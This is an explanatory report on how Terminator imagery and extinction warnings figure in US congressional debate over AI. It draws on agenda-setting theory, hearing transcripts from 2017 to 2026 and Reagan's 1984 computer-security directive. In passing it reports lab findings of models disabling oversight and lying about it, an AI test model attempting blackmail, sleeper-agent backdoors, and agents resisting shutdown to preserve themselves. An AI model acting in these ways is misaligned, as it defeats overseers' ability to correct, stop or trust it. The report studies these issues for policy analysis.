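# Terminator rhetoric about AI and the agenda of the US Congress

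## Background: the film, the frame and how Congress picks its issues

Terminator rhetoric is the use of the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer turns on humanity, to talk about artificial intelligence (AI). American politicians, officials and commentators use it both to warn of danger and to mock people who do. It overlaps with catastrophe language, a wider category that covers any claim that AI could cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, with or without a film reference. In 2026 members of Congress introduced bills that would require a "kill switch" for powerful AI models, and there was a round of extinction warnings in September. Whether the language helped produce the bills or only spread at the same time depends on how Congress chooses what to work on.

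### The film and the researchers' argument

James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) follows a cyborg assassin, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, who travels back from 2029 to kill Sarah Connor before she can give birth to the future leader of a human resistance. The assassin serves Skynet, a defense computer network that became intelligent, judged all people to be a threat and started a nuclear war to exterminate them. The sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), explains how the war began. Congress passes a bill to fund Skynet, the military removes human decisions from strategic defense, and the system becomes self-aware and launches its missiles when its panicked operators try to switch it off.

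Some AI researchers argue that a real system could bring about a similar outcome in a less dramatic way. They call this loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, lists three conditions for severe cases. The system would have to be capable of undermining human control, it would have to tend to use that capability, and people would have to deploy it where it had the access and opportunity to do so.

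The propensity sounds the most like fiction. Developers train models by rewarding behavior, and they cannot fully predict what a model will learn from the rewards. In one experiment the report describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only under training conditions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that even an innocuous-seeming goal can lead an AI agent to seek self-preservation and power, because it cannot finish its task if someone switches it off. An agent could therefore resist shutdown without being hostile. Researchers have seen small-scale versions of this in the laboratory, where models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements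 about what they had done.

The *Terminator 2* backstory meets all three conditions. Skynet is capable, it treats shutdown as an attack, and the Pentagon has already given it control of the missiles. Yet people who work on AI risk have mostly disowned the comparison. In *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, an undated explainer, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, complains about news stories that carry a picture of an armed robot. It says these stories combine three misconceptions, about consciousness, evil and robots. The institute worries instead about AI that competently pursues the wrong goals. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, would need "merely an internet connection" to cause trouble, not a metal body.

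The contrast between an evil Skynet and the AI that researchers worry about is weaker than its popularity suggests. The pseudonymous writer skluug reviewed the films' dialogue in a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum and found no hatred in it. In the first film, Skynet "saw all people as a threat"; in the second, it fights back when people try to pull the plug. Skynet is trying to preserve itself, which is close to the motive in the researchers' argument. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in 2021 that the films' robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity," but the script supports skluug's reading.

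Other differences hold up better. Skynet becomes a threat when it becomes self-aware, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the relevant capabilities by a system's observable outputs and makes no assumption about consciousness. Skynet decides humanity's fate in a microsecond, whereas the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that a real loss of control will emerge gradually, as models gain influence over social and economic decisions, although some researchers defend sudden-takeover scenarios. Humans in the film also have a fighting chance, which a superintelligence might not leave them; skluug concedes that the accurate phrase may be "worse than Terminator." Loss of control also may not require a machine to take charge. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), people lose control when they can no longer set goals and reliably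 achieve them, and enough disruption from AI could cause that.

The film also presents the outcome as certain, while experts disagree about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes some experts who consider extinction plausible and others who think that systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. The report judged that the systems of its day could not cause a loss of control, but it relied on evidence published before December 2025, which is old for this field. In October 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* still found only "weak plausibility" for such scenarios, and treated that finding as a reason to keep monitoring. A legislator who speaks of extinction is therefore taking one side in an unresolved dispute among experts.

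### Alarm, dismissal and warnings without a film

People use Terminator framing, which presents AI through the films' story, for opposite purposes. Some use it to warn that the story could come true. "AI risk is like Terminator," skluug wrote, recommending that advocates say so openly because listeners already understand the plot. The commentator Matthew Yglesias endorsed the idea in *The case for Terminator analogies*, published in the newsletter Slow Boring, but admitted that most people remember the films for a time-traveling android who gets into fights.

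Speakers can also use the film to dismiss fears about AI. Curtin gives two examples in *Apocalypse Delayed*. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, titled a 2019 blog post on AI "Still a Long Way from Judgment Day" and then discussed safer highways and biased sentencing software. At a public event on AI in the movies, Yisong Yue, a computing professor at the California Institute of Technology, called many of the ways AI kills people in films "completely ludicrous," but accepted that AI could do a lot of harm by other means. Dismissals like these deny a danger and also move the audience's attention to other problems.

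Some catastrophe language makes no reference to film. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses human extinction in the vocabulary of capabilities and deployment. In 2017 Elon Musk warned the National Governors Association that AI was an "existential risk," a term for a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An opponent can still attach the film to such a warning afterward, as Don Howard of the University of Notre Dame did when he illustrated his rebuttal of Musk with a still from *Terminator 2*.

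A count of "Terminator" mentions in congressional speech will combine alarmed members with amused ones and miss those who warn of extinction without referring to the film. It will also include people such as Piper, who believe in the risk and mention the film only to reject the comparison. These uses could affect Congress in different ways, and the effects could cancel out. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that people in AI policy often regard loss of control as speculative and close to science fiction. If so, a member who cites the film as a warning may confirm a colleague's suspicion that the subject is not serious.

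### Frames and agendas

Social scientists call a way of presenting an issue a frame, an idea they usually trace to the sociologist Erving Goffman's *Frame Analysis* (1974). A frame emphasizes one problem, cause and remedy over others. When AI is framed as a race with China, the problem is falling behind, the cause is underinvestment or red tape, and the remedy is money and lighter rules. When it is framed through Skynet, the problem is a machine that escapes its makers' control, the cause is their decision to trust it, and the remedy is an off switch or a ban.

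Agenda-setting is the process that determines which issues get officials' attention. The political scientist John Kingdon studied it by interviewing people in and around the federal government about health and transportation policy. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three streams that run largely independently. In the problem stream, people come to regard a condition as something government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals and discard those that are unworkable or clash with prevailing values. The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups and the national mood. An issue has its best chance of advancing when the three streams meet in a brief "policy window." Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that a crisis can open a window, and so can policy entrepreneurs, people or groups who work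 to push a problem or a remedy onto the agenda.

Kingdon also distinguished the subjects officials are paying attention to from the decision agenda, the much shorter list of subjects on which they are about to act. A striking problem or a change of mood can get a subject talked about, but to reach the decision agenda it usually also needs a worked-out proposal and political support. Catastrophe language plausibly affects the problem stream and the public mood. It contributes much less to the policy stream, because a drafter told "do not build Skynet" would still have to decide which models a law covers, who inspects them and what the penalty is.

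Kingdon's windows are short, and Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out to explain why so little happens between them. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they argued that small communities of officials, companies and experts handle most policy quietly, helped by a favorable public image of the subject. Congress as a whole can attend to only a few things at once, so it leaves these communities alone. When critics succeed in changing the image, new committees, courts or agencies claim a role, and policy may shift abruptly. Civilian nuclear power was a leading case. The public had associated it with progress but came to see it as dangerous, and its protected position collapsed. Baumgartner and Jones called this pattern punctuated equilibrium. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* presents it as a single theory that explains both why programs continue much as they did the year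 before and why policy occasionally changes dramatically when public understanding of a problem shifts.

This makes it hard to judge rhetoric by its results. The theory predicts years of warnings with no legislation even when the warnings eventually succeed, but the same thing would happen if the warnings had no effect.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events, which are sudden, fairly rare and harmful events that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. Their influence depended heavily on whether an organized group was ready to use them. Congress had argued over proposals on oil spill liability for more than a decade before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989. The spill made further delay hard to defend, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.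 Even a vivid prediction of disaster is not a focusing event in this sense, because nothing has happened yet.

### From a remark to a law

The distance between attention and action is easier to see as a series of steps.

| Step | What happens | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Remark | A member mentions the issue in a speech, an interview or a question to a witness | One member's attention, at almost no cost |
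| Hearing | A committee or subcommittee chair calls witnesses | A claim on scarce committee time |
| Bill | A member introduces legislative text | Someone has a remedy; one member can do this alone |
| Committee | The committee amends the bill and votes to send it to the full chamber | A place on, or close to, the decision agenda |
| Floor | The full House or Senate passes it | Enough support, or little enough resistance, in one chamber |
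| Enactment | Both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto | A law |

Measures do not always go through the stages in order. Hearings can come before or after a bill, and leaders sometimes fold a provision into larger legislation, such as the annual defense authorization act, so that it becomes law without its own floor vote. The Senate can also pass a measure immediately by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, if no senator objects. Passage by unanimous consent shows that no senator chose to block the measure, which is weaker evidence of priority than a contested vote.

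The number of bills falls most steeply between introduction and committee approval. Members introduce many thousands of bills in each two-year Congress, and only a few hundred become law. Speeches, hearings and new bills take relatively little effort, so evidence that a warning led to one of them supports no conclusion about committee votes or enactment.

### What it would take to show an effect

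Suppose a senator describes Skynet in a speech and then introduces a bill to restrain AI. The senator may have already wanted the bill and used the film to promote it, rather than been persuaded by it. To show that the rhetoric had influence, a researcher would first need to show that it reached members before they changed what they were doing. The researcher would also need a comparison, ideally with similar members who did not encounter the rhetoric, or who encountered a different argument for the same policy. There should also be some trace of the connection in drafts, staff recollections or members' own explanations. A randomized experiment can establish the order and provide the comparison, but usually only for an outcome such as an opinion or a reply to an email, several steps short of a law.

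The researcher would then have to deal with the other forces that push Congress toward AI.

Real incidents are the most obvious possible driver of the agenda. If they do drive it, activity should cluster after particular failures, and bills should address what went wrong in them. Several AI incidents occurred in the summer of 2026, so it is hard to attribute whatever came afterward to the September warnings alone.

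Lobbying leaves different evidence, in the form of provisions that match a draft by a company or an advocacy group. Companies may also want a federal AI law because it could preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject. A bill whose sponsors talk about human survival could then advance because of its preemption clause.

Competition with China was on the agenda early. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, coded 63 strategic AI documents that the federal government had curated from 2016 to 2020. The overwhelming majority of the focusing events and indicators in them concerned economic benefits and geopolitics. Ethical language was also common but often did not lead to specific policy. The documents show that Washington had a full AI agenda without extinction warnings, but they reflect federal strategy before ChatGPT and cannot show what moves Congress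 now. Where rivalry with China is the motive, one would expect export controls and research funding more than shutdown requirements.

Party politics could account for much of the rest. The party that controls a chamber chooses its committee chairs, and an approaching election changes what members gain by raising a subject that worries voters. If party explains members' support for a bill, that support should follow party lines or the president's position, regardless of how much Terminator rhetoric members have heard.

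These explanations can also work together with rhetoric, which makes it difficult to test the effect of rhetoric separately. When an AI system does something its developers did not intend, somebody has to tell Congress whether the episode was a software fault, a security lapse or an early case of machines escaping human control. Catastrophe language may matter most at that moment, by shaping which kind of problem Congress takes the incident to be. To detect such an effect, a researcher would have to compare how members responded to similar incidents that were described to them differently.

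## What members of Congress have said, from 2017 to early 2026

A remark commits a member of Congress to almost nothing, so it matters what the member asked for next. From 2017 to the spring of 2026, members of both parties used the *Terminator* image, or language about catastrophe that didn't mention a film, in four main ways. Some used it to warn about AI. Others said the movies gave the wrong picture of AI and pointed to nearer problems. Some insisted that the subject was "not science fiction" to show that they were serious, and others argued that the United States had to build powerful AI before a rival did. Members often combined these uses in one statement.

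### The movies as the wrong picture

In May 2017 Reps. John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, and Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, formed the House AI Caucus to educate their colleagues about the technology. Elon Musk issued his warning to the governors two months later, and both men played it down in an interview with NPR that October (*Lawmakers*). Olson said that machines taking over the world "won't happen," and that people of his generation hear "AI" and think of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which "is not the AI we know right now."

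Delaney was less categorical than Olson, who had denied the danger. "We all think about the Terminator movies," Delaney said, and he granted that armed drones might one day "kill 10,000 people in 30 seconds." But he expected "a thousand opportunities for human intervention" before then, and he assumed that government and companies would use the time to work out rules together.

Their Future of AI Act was modest. It would have created an advisory committee on AI at the Commerce Department, and Delaney also wanted the Treasury, Defense and Labor departments to report on how AI would affect markets, weapons and jobs over the next five to 25 years. The bill did not become law, but the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 directed the Commerce Department to set up a similar committee. The idea probably succeeded more because Congress finds it much easier to ask for advice than to regulate an industry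 than because of anything the two men said about movies.

In May 2023 The Washington Post reported that Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, had often told people the biggest risk from AI was not "an army of evil robots with red laser eyes." The image is recognizably the Terminator, although he did not name it. He worried instead about data privacy, antitrust, cybercrime and AI's power to influence human behavior. He compared ChatGPT to a parrot, which can produce amazing sentences without understanding them.

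Obernolte wanted a national data privacy law and had introduced a bill to help the Defense Department buy AI-powered cybersecurity systems. He opposed both a pause in AI development and a new agency for AI. He had proposed nothing on the new chatbots because, he said, Congress cannot write protective rules "if you don't understand what you're trying to protect against." If he is right, the film could do practical harm by leading legislators to guard against the wrong thing.

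By the spring of 2024 Obernolte was leading the House's AI task force, and he told the Associated Press that lawmakers needed a clear-eyed understanding of the technology. In the same article Rep. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who was studying for a master's degree in machine learning, said that "there won't be robots with red eyes coming after us any time soon," but added that there were "deeper existential risks." The next sentence lists job losses, biased results and deepfakes, none of which threatens human survival, though it is unclear whether the list is Beyer's or the reporter's. Beyer may not have been warning of extinction, although someone searching for the phrase "existential risks" would count him as doing so.

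### "Not science fiction"

Sen. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, opened a Judiciary subcommittee hearing on May 16, 2023, by playing a recording in which a software clone of his voice read remarks written by ChatGPT. He said advances like these "are no longer fantasies of science fiction. They are real and present." According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the dangers he listed were disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women and voice-cloning fraud, not killer machines. He said that "perhaps the biggest nightmare" was the loss of jobs.

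The main witness was Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Later in the hearing, Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity," then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs." Altman answered the question about jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that jobs were not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not told the senators what was. Altman then said, without mentioning extinction, that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong."

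The subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, asked whether AI would turn out like the printing press, which spread knowledge and liberty, or like the atom bomb. He did not choose between them, and his questions were about election manipulation and targeted advertising. Blumenthal called for companies to test their systems, disclose known risks, give independent researchers access and accept liability for harm. Altman went further than either senator's opening statement, suggesting that the government license and test models above a certain level of capability.

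By the second hearing, ten weeks later on July 25, Blumenthal's language had changed. He said that people at home kept using the word "scary" and that, however much he talked about curing diseases, they focused on "the science fiction image of an intelligence device out of control." He said the witnesses' written testimony reinforced those nightmares, and he spoke of "potentially even human extinction." His two examples in the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024), were an AI that resists being turned off and an AI that responds to a nonexistent attack with nuclear weapons. Both are close to the plot of *Terminator 2*, but he named no film and said, "The future is not science fiction or fantasy. It's not even the future."

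This time he asked for more. He wanted a regulatory agency that would also fund research into countermeasures against out-of-control AI, along with licenses for high-risk development, outside testing, and labels on AI-generated content. He also wanted legal limits on AI in elections and in nuclear warfare. Other members had introduced a bill on AI in nuclear warfare that April. He and Hawley had already introduced a bill to deny AI companies the legal immunity that protects social media platforms. In September 2023 the two senators announced a broader legislative framework. The Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence* quotes him calling it "a blueprint for a path forward."

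Blumenthal's statements cannot show that his stronger language led to his stronger proposals, because he seems to have taken the fears and the remedies from the same people at about the same time. Altman had suggested licensing in May, and at the same hearing Marcus had suggested a cabinet-level organization for AI. The witnesses in July, who included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, warned about loss of control and also suggested ways to regulate AI.

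Hawley backed much the same legislation for different reasons. In July he asked, "You want to talk about a dystopia?" and described a world in which two or three corporations control AI and act like governments, which he called "the true nightmare." He prioritized workers, children, consumers and national security, and the remedy he stressed was the right of Americans to sue AI companies.

Speakers have also used "not science fiction" to encourage wider use of AI. Reynolds (2023), in *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, quotes congressional testimony by Air Force Lieutenant General John Shanahan about getting the armed forces to adopt the technology. Shanahan said people had to "believe it's real and not just science fiction," and that they would not believe it until they had seen it work. Telling an audience to take AI seriously in this way can support either restraining the technology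 or buying it.

### Alarm

Sen. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, said at a hearing of a Homeland Security subcommittee on September 19, 2023, that he was among those "more terrified about AI" than hopeful. He saw "enormous risks to humanity at large" as well as to national security and jobs. The transcript, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023), records the remedies he had heard others suggest: an international agreement, a new federal agency, a trial period before companies release a new model, and tracking of the most powerful chips. He endorsed none of them, and he doubted that an international agreement or chip tracking was realistic.

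The subcommittee's chair, Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, used calmer language but asked for more. She said Congress had paid too little attention to "catastrophic risks," such as AI that helps terrorists develop unconventional weapons. She was working on a framework to support research into AI whose basic design would prevent criminal abuse and unexpected harmful behavior. Without mentioning extinction or a film, she said Congress should eventually require AI hardware to run only fundamentally safe systems, which would be a drastic intervention in the computer industry.

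In June 2025, the House committee on competition with China held a hearing titled "Authoritarians and Algorithms: Why U.S. AI Must Lead." Its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, played what he said was a clip from *The Matrix* and described "a rogue AI army" that had broken loose from human control. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who worked from the video, complains in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that the clip was not from *The Matrix*. Krishnamoorthi then said that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks) to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to humans.

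Mowshowitz agrees with the aim but points out that nobody knows how to guarantee either condition. The proposal states the result Congress wants but not how a company would achieve it or how an inspector would check it. In Kingdon's terms, it belongs more to the problem stream than the policy stream.

Other members at that hearing were alarmed by laboratory results rather than fiction. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about a test in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, tried to blackmail an engineer, and about research on "sleeper agents," models that behave normally until something triggers them. Jack Clark of Anthropic replied that testing could address such risks. "I'm not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn said, "but thank you for your answer." He then asked which strategic mistakes Congress should avoid, but suggested no safeguard himself. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said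 AI systems would soon be able to conduct their own research and development, and later asked what mattered most for winning the race.

The policy analyst Peter Wildeford called the hearing the most serious congressional discussion of AGI in history. Mowshowitz was pleased by some of the questions but reported that most of the talk was about beating China. Both judgments can be right, since Congress had discussed AGI so little before.

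At a House Oversight subcommittee hearing on September 17, 2025, the chair, South Carolina Republican Nancy Mace, asked when the "singularity" would arrive, a term for the point at which AI systems build their own successors and the future becomes impossible to predict. She then asked Samuel Hammond, an economist at a technology think tank, what worried him most about it. "That we lose control in some manner," he said, either of the AI systems themselves or of the spread of powerful capabilities. Mace replied that such an AI might "hack every system, every grid everywhere all at the same time." When she next questioned the witnesses, she asked how to keep advanced chips out of China and whether the House had its own version of a Senate bill to give American companies the first chance to buy those chips.

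At the same hearing Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, read out a passage by the mathematician I. J. Good, who predicted that an "ultraintelligent machine" would design better machines, leave human intelligence far behind, and be the last invention that people ever needed to make. Burlison's quotation stopped before the condition at the end of Good's sentence, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He used the passage to introduce a question about AI's recent successes at improving itself. Later he asked how anyone could give an AI values when people cannot agree on values themselves, and Hammond told him that the problem was unsolved. In the transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), no member proposes a measure against loss of control. The members spent most of their time on jobs, electricity, chips, privacy and state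 laws.

On April 16, 2026, members of the Oversight Committee met executives and academics at a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power." Anthropic had recently announced that its Mythos model was so good at getting past cybersecurity defenses that only selected customers could use it. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction." Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us," and then asked the government to seriously fund AI safety research.

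*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an AP account reposted by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, reports no proposal from Crane. Min, a California Democrat, feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not prepare for AI's effects on people's lives. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, wanted "common sense guardrails" but had no faith that Congress would provide them. Burlison said one company's automated factories were the closest thing to *Star Trek* he had ever seen, and asked what congressional districts could do to attract AI firms.

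### The race against rivals

Members who appeal to a race with China often also acknowledge the dangers of AI. At a House Science Committee hearing in June 2023, the chairman, Frank Lucas, an Oklahoma Republican, said that the country that led in commercial and military AI would have "a decisive advantage" over others. The senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren of California, noted that some people had "posited existential risks to the very nature of our society." Yet both asked for much the same thing, federal investment in research and the workforce (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

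At a December 2023 hearing, Mace listed risks that included cyberattacks and the use of AI to make biological weapons, then said that if the United States fell behind China, "all other risks seem tame by comparison." The House Oversight Committee's transcript, *White House Policy on AI* (2024), also shows her backing efforts to recruit AI experts into government. The senior Democrat, Gerald Connolly of Virginia, also warned of being left behind by China and concluded that the country needed more research money and its own clear rules for AI. At the June 2025 hearing, Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, predicted that the first country to reach superintelligence would "likely emerge as the superpower of the 21st century." He asked the witnesses about a Manhattan Project for AI.

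These members did not mention Terminators, but Pentagon officials who made the argument did. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum" about how people would know what was in the mind of a machine that could kill, and what adversaries would do with one. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" and those machines made decisions faster, even if the decisions were bad.

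Reynolds objects that such talk can feed the competition it describes. It invites listeners to imagine a war in which "they" have Terminators and "we" do not, and to conclude that building faster is the way to stay safe. It also draws attention away from how armed forces use AI, which is mostly to sort data, analyze intelligence and help select targets. These systems already affect who lives and dies. Reynolds does not accuse the officials of bad intent, and he accepts that fiction can help analysts think about unfamiliar situations.

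Those who believe the United States is in an AI race with China reply that the race is real whatever anyone says about movies, and the threats they cite don't depend on a killer robot. Mace argued that suppressing American innovation would not stop China from developing the technology. Lucas cited a Stanford ranking in which nine of the ten universities that published the most AI papers were Chinese. Hammond told the House in September 2025 that China had added more than 400 gigawatts of electricity capacity in a year while the United States had added roughly none. In a January 2026 statement, Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who by then chaired the Science Committee, pointed to research espionage and AI-enabled cyberattacks (Babin, in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at AI Hearing*).

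That evidence establishes a rivalry, but not that speed is the right response. Mowshowitz points out that a rival that copies quickly will also copy a faster pace. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who testified in June 2025, distinguished the ordinary contest with China from a race of "humanity against time," in which any country that builds superintelligence could lose control of it. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, also started from the threat of China but called for an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme uses of AI.

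Reynolds shows that officials used the image and gives good reasons to think that rhetoric can shape relations between great powers, but he does not trace a weapons program or a budget to a remark about Terminators. One writer has also cited the race as a reason to avoid such rhetoric, arguing in a Fox News commentary that America could lose its lead in AI if policymakers use fictional scenarios to justify regulation.

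### Whether a proposal followed

Most of the members who used catastrophe language proposed something, but so did most of the members who dismissed it. Delaney and Olson had a bill, and Obernolte had one too. Whether a member proposed something is therefore weak evidence of the language's effect.

A stricter test is whether the request would address the danger that the speaker had described. Blumenthal's research on countermeasures, Hassan's restrictions on hardware, Krishnamoorthi's alignment requirement and Moulton's international agreement all meet this test, though all four were still at an early stage when the members described them. Export controls on chips, which interested Mace, might slow China down but would not help Americans keep control of their own systems. Crane and Dunn only asked sharp questions, which place no demand on anyone, though a member who has just heard of a risk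 has good reason to ask before legislating.

The most specific measure against loss of control came from a witness, Stuart Russell. In July 2023 he asked the Senate Judiciary Committee panel to require a kill switch to shut down any AI system that hacked into other machines or copied itself. Members introduced kill switch bills in 2026.

Both Republicans (Romney, Dunn and Crane) and Democrats (Blumenthal and Krishnamoorthi) were alarmed. The more detailed requests came from Democrats, but Blumenthal and Hassan were chairing their subcommittees at the time, which gave them the staff and hearing schedule to develop legislation. With so few examples, we can't tell how much of the difference was due to party and how much to being chair.

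### How remarks get noticed

Anyone who collects striking remarks will overestimate how often members make them, because press offices, law firms and advocacy groups have already selected some of them. For example, the Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal put his line about science fiction at the top of its press release, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, and the law firm Crowell & Moring adapted the end of the line for the title of a client bulletin, *The Future is Here* (2023). The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said in *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) that it had picked out quotes about global security risks and that members had also discussed privacy, misinformation and jobs.

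*Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, summarizes the May 2023 session as a discussion of election integrity and company liability. The headline does not mention his atom bomb comparison.

Journalists added some of the drama. NPR illustrated its 2017 interview with a photograph of a Terminator robot and used a headline telling readers not to judge AI by the movies, which put the point more neatly than either congressman had. The AP's 2024 article mentioned *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* in the reporter's paraphrase, so Obernolte may or may not have named them. For its headline on the April 2026 roundtable, the AP used the phrase "fears of 'destruction,'" taking the word "destruction" from Crane's question. Other members had asked about government data, sexual deepfakes, energy use and the war with Iran.

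Full transcripts correct for some of this, because they preserve the hours of talk about electricity and job training that surround a memorable line. But they cover only the hearings that somebody chose to read, and establishing how common the language is takes a systematic count. Transcripts also can't show whether a member believed what he said or whether it changed a colleague's mind. Blumenthal's account suggests that voters may influence senators. He said he had tried to tell people about the benefits of AI, but they kept coming back to the machine out of control.

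## Earlier cases in which fiction is said to have moved policy

It is hard to tell whether a film reference at a hearing changed anyone's plans, because such remarks leave few traces. Some other episodes left more to examine. Presidents Ronald Reagan and Joe Biden each watched a film about a dangerous computer at Camp David and later signed an order on the same technology. Activists campaigned against weapons they called "killer robots," and members of Congress wrote a bill to stop AI from launching nuclear missiles, as Skynet does in the Terminator films. Judging fiction's influence in each case depends on who credits it, what officials were already doing, and what changed.

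### *WarGames* and the 1984 directive

In *WarGames*, a teenager hacks into the main computer of NORAD, the military command that watches for attacks on North America, and nearly starts a world war. The film opened on June 3, 1983, and Reagan watched it the next night. In *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, the journalist Fred Kaplan (2016) concedes that movies rarely influence public policy but argues that this one "directly influenced" Washington's approach to cyberattacks and computer surveillance.

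His evidence is an anecdote that Kaplan tells at length in *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber warfare. On June 8 Reagan met his advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss missiles and arms talks. He retold the plot of *WarGames* and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Some of the legislators suppressed smiles. A week later Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think." Memos, studies and meetings followed, and on September 17, 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, a policy for protecting the government's computers and communications. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* repeats Kaplan's account and calls the film one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy.

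The film looks less important in light of earlier work on computer security. In April 1967 Willis Ware, who headed computer science at the RAND Corporation, a think tank funded by the Air Force, warned that anyone with certain skills could break into a computer network and roam through it. The same year, a Defense Department agency asked the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, to take charge of computer security. According to the NSA's internal history, testers attacked a Defense Intelligence Agency system in 1972, and one of them took control of it from a distant terminal. The NSA formally opened a Computer Security Center on January 1, 1981, two and a half years before Reagan asked his question.

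Earlier presidents had also addressed part of the problem. In September 1976 Gerald Ford directed officials to protect defense contractors' communications from Soviet interception and to plan for protecting other private networks (Aftergood, *In 1976, NSA Was Tasked to Help Secure Private Communications*, 2012). Jimmy Carter issued a directive on telecommunications in 1977. Reagan's directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), replaced Carter's but kept the programs begun under it. It was therefore partly an update, but it added computers, so Kaplan can still fairly call it the first presidential directive on computer security.

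A routing slip attached to the CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) records that Kenneth deGraffenreid, of the National Security Council staff, convened a small group to rewrite Carter's directive. The group first met on August 29, less than 12 weeks after Reagan put his question to Vessey, and worked from a draft by the NSA. The timing fits Kaplan's story, but it would also fit a routine revision by a new administration. The slip describes the addition of computers, and the larger role it would give the NSA, as controversial.

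The deputy director of the CIA then got the computer provisions removed, and correspondence in a CIA file (1983) shows agencies commenting that December on a draft about communications security. By February 6, 1984, the NSA had written another draft that put back "all the things we were against in the earlier version," as one CIA official complained. The CIA (1984) objected that the NSA would set standards for the whole government's systems, that the Pentagon's authority would extend beyond national security information, and that the heads of other agencies could lose the right to buy their own word processors.

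Neither the CIA's notes nor the NSA's account of the directive mentions *WarGames*. That is weak evidence against Kaplan, since an official quarreling over word processors had no reason to discuss a film. But the drafters dropped the part of the directive that the film could best explain, and it returned in a draft by an agency that stood to gain from it. The privacy group EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987* quotes a later memo in which an NSA official wrote that the agency "engineered" the directive "through the Reagan Administration." The internal history instead lists as causes Soviet eavesdropping, security at the Moscow embassy, fear of computer break-ins and the exposure of John Walker's spy ring. The last cannot be right, because Walker was arrested in May 1985, eight months after Reagan signed the directive.

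Reagan's question probably made the subject more urgent and helped officials who already wanted a new policy, but they did not get the policy from it. The film was not an independent source of the warning either, because its screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, had consulted Ware around 1980. They asked him whether an outsider could really dial into NORAD's computer, and he told them that some officers left a port open so they could work from home. Ware's warning thus reached the president through the film, 16 years after he first gave it.

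Congress undid much of the result. Rep. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, objected to giving a military spy agency power over civilian computers, and the Computer Security Act of 1987 returned responsibility for most unclassified civilian systems to the Commerce Department. A letter from the National Security Council (1992) refers to a revised directive that President George H. W. Bush signed in July 1990. Kaplan himself writes that the issue vanished from high-level politics for about a dozen years.

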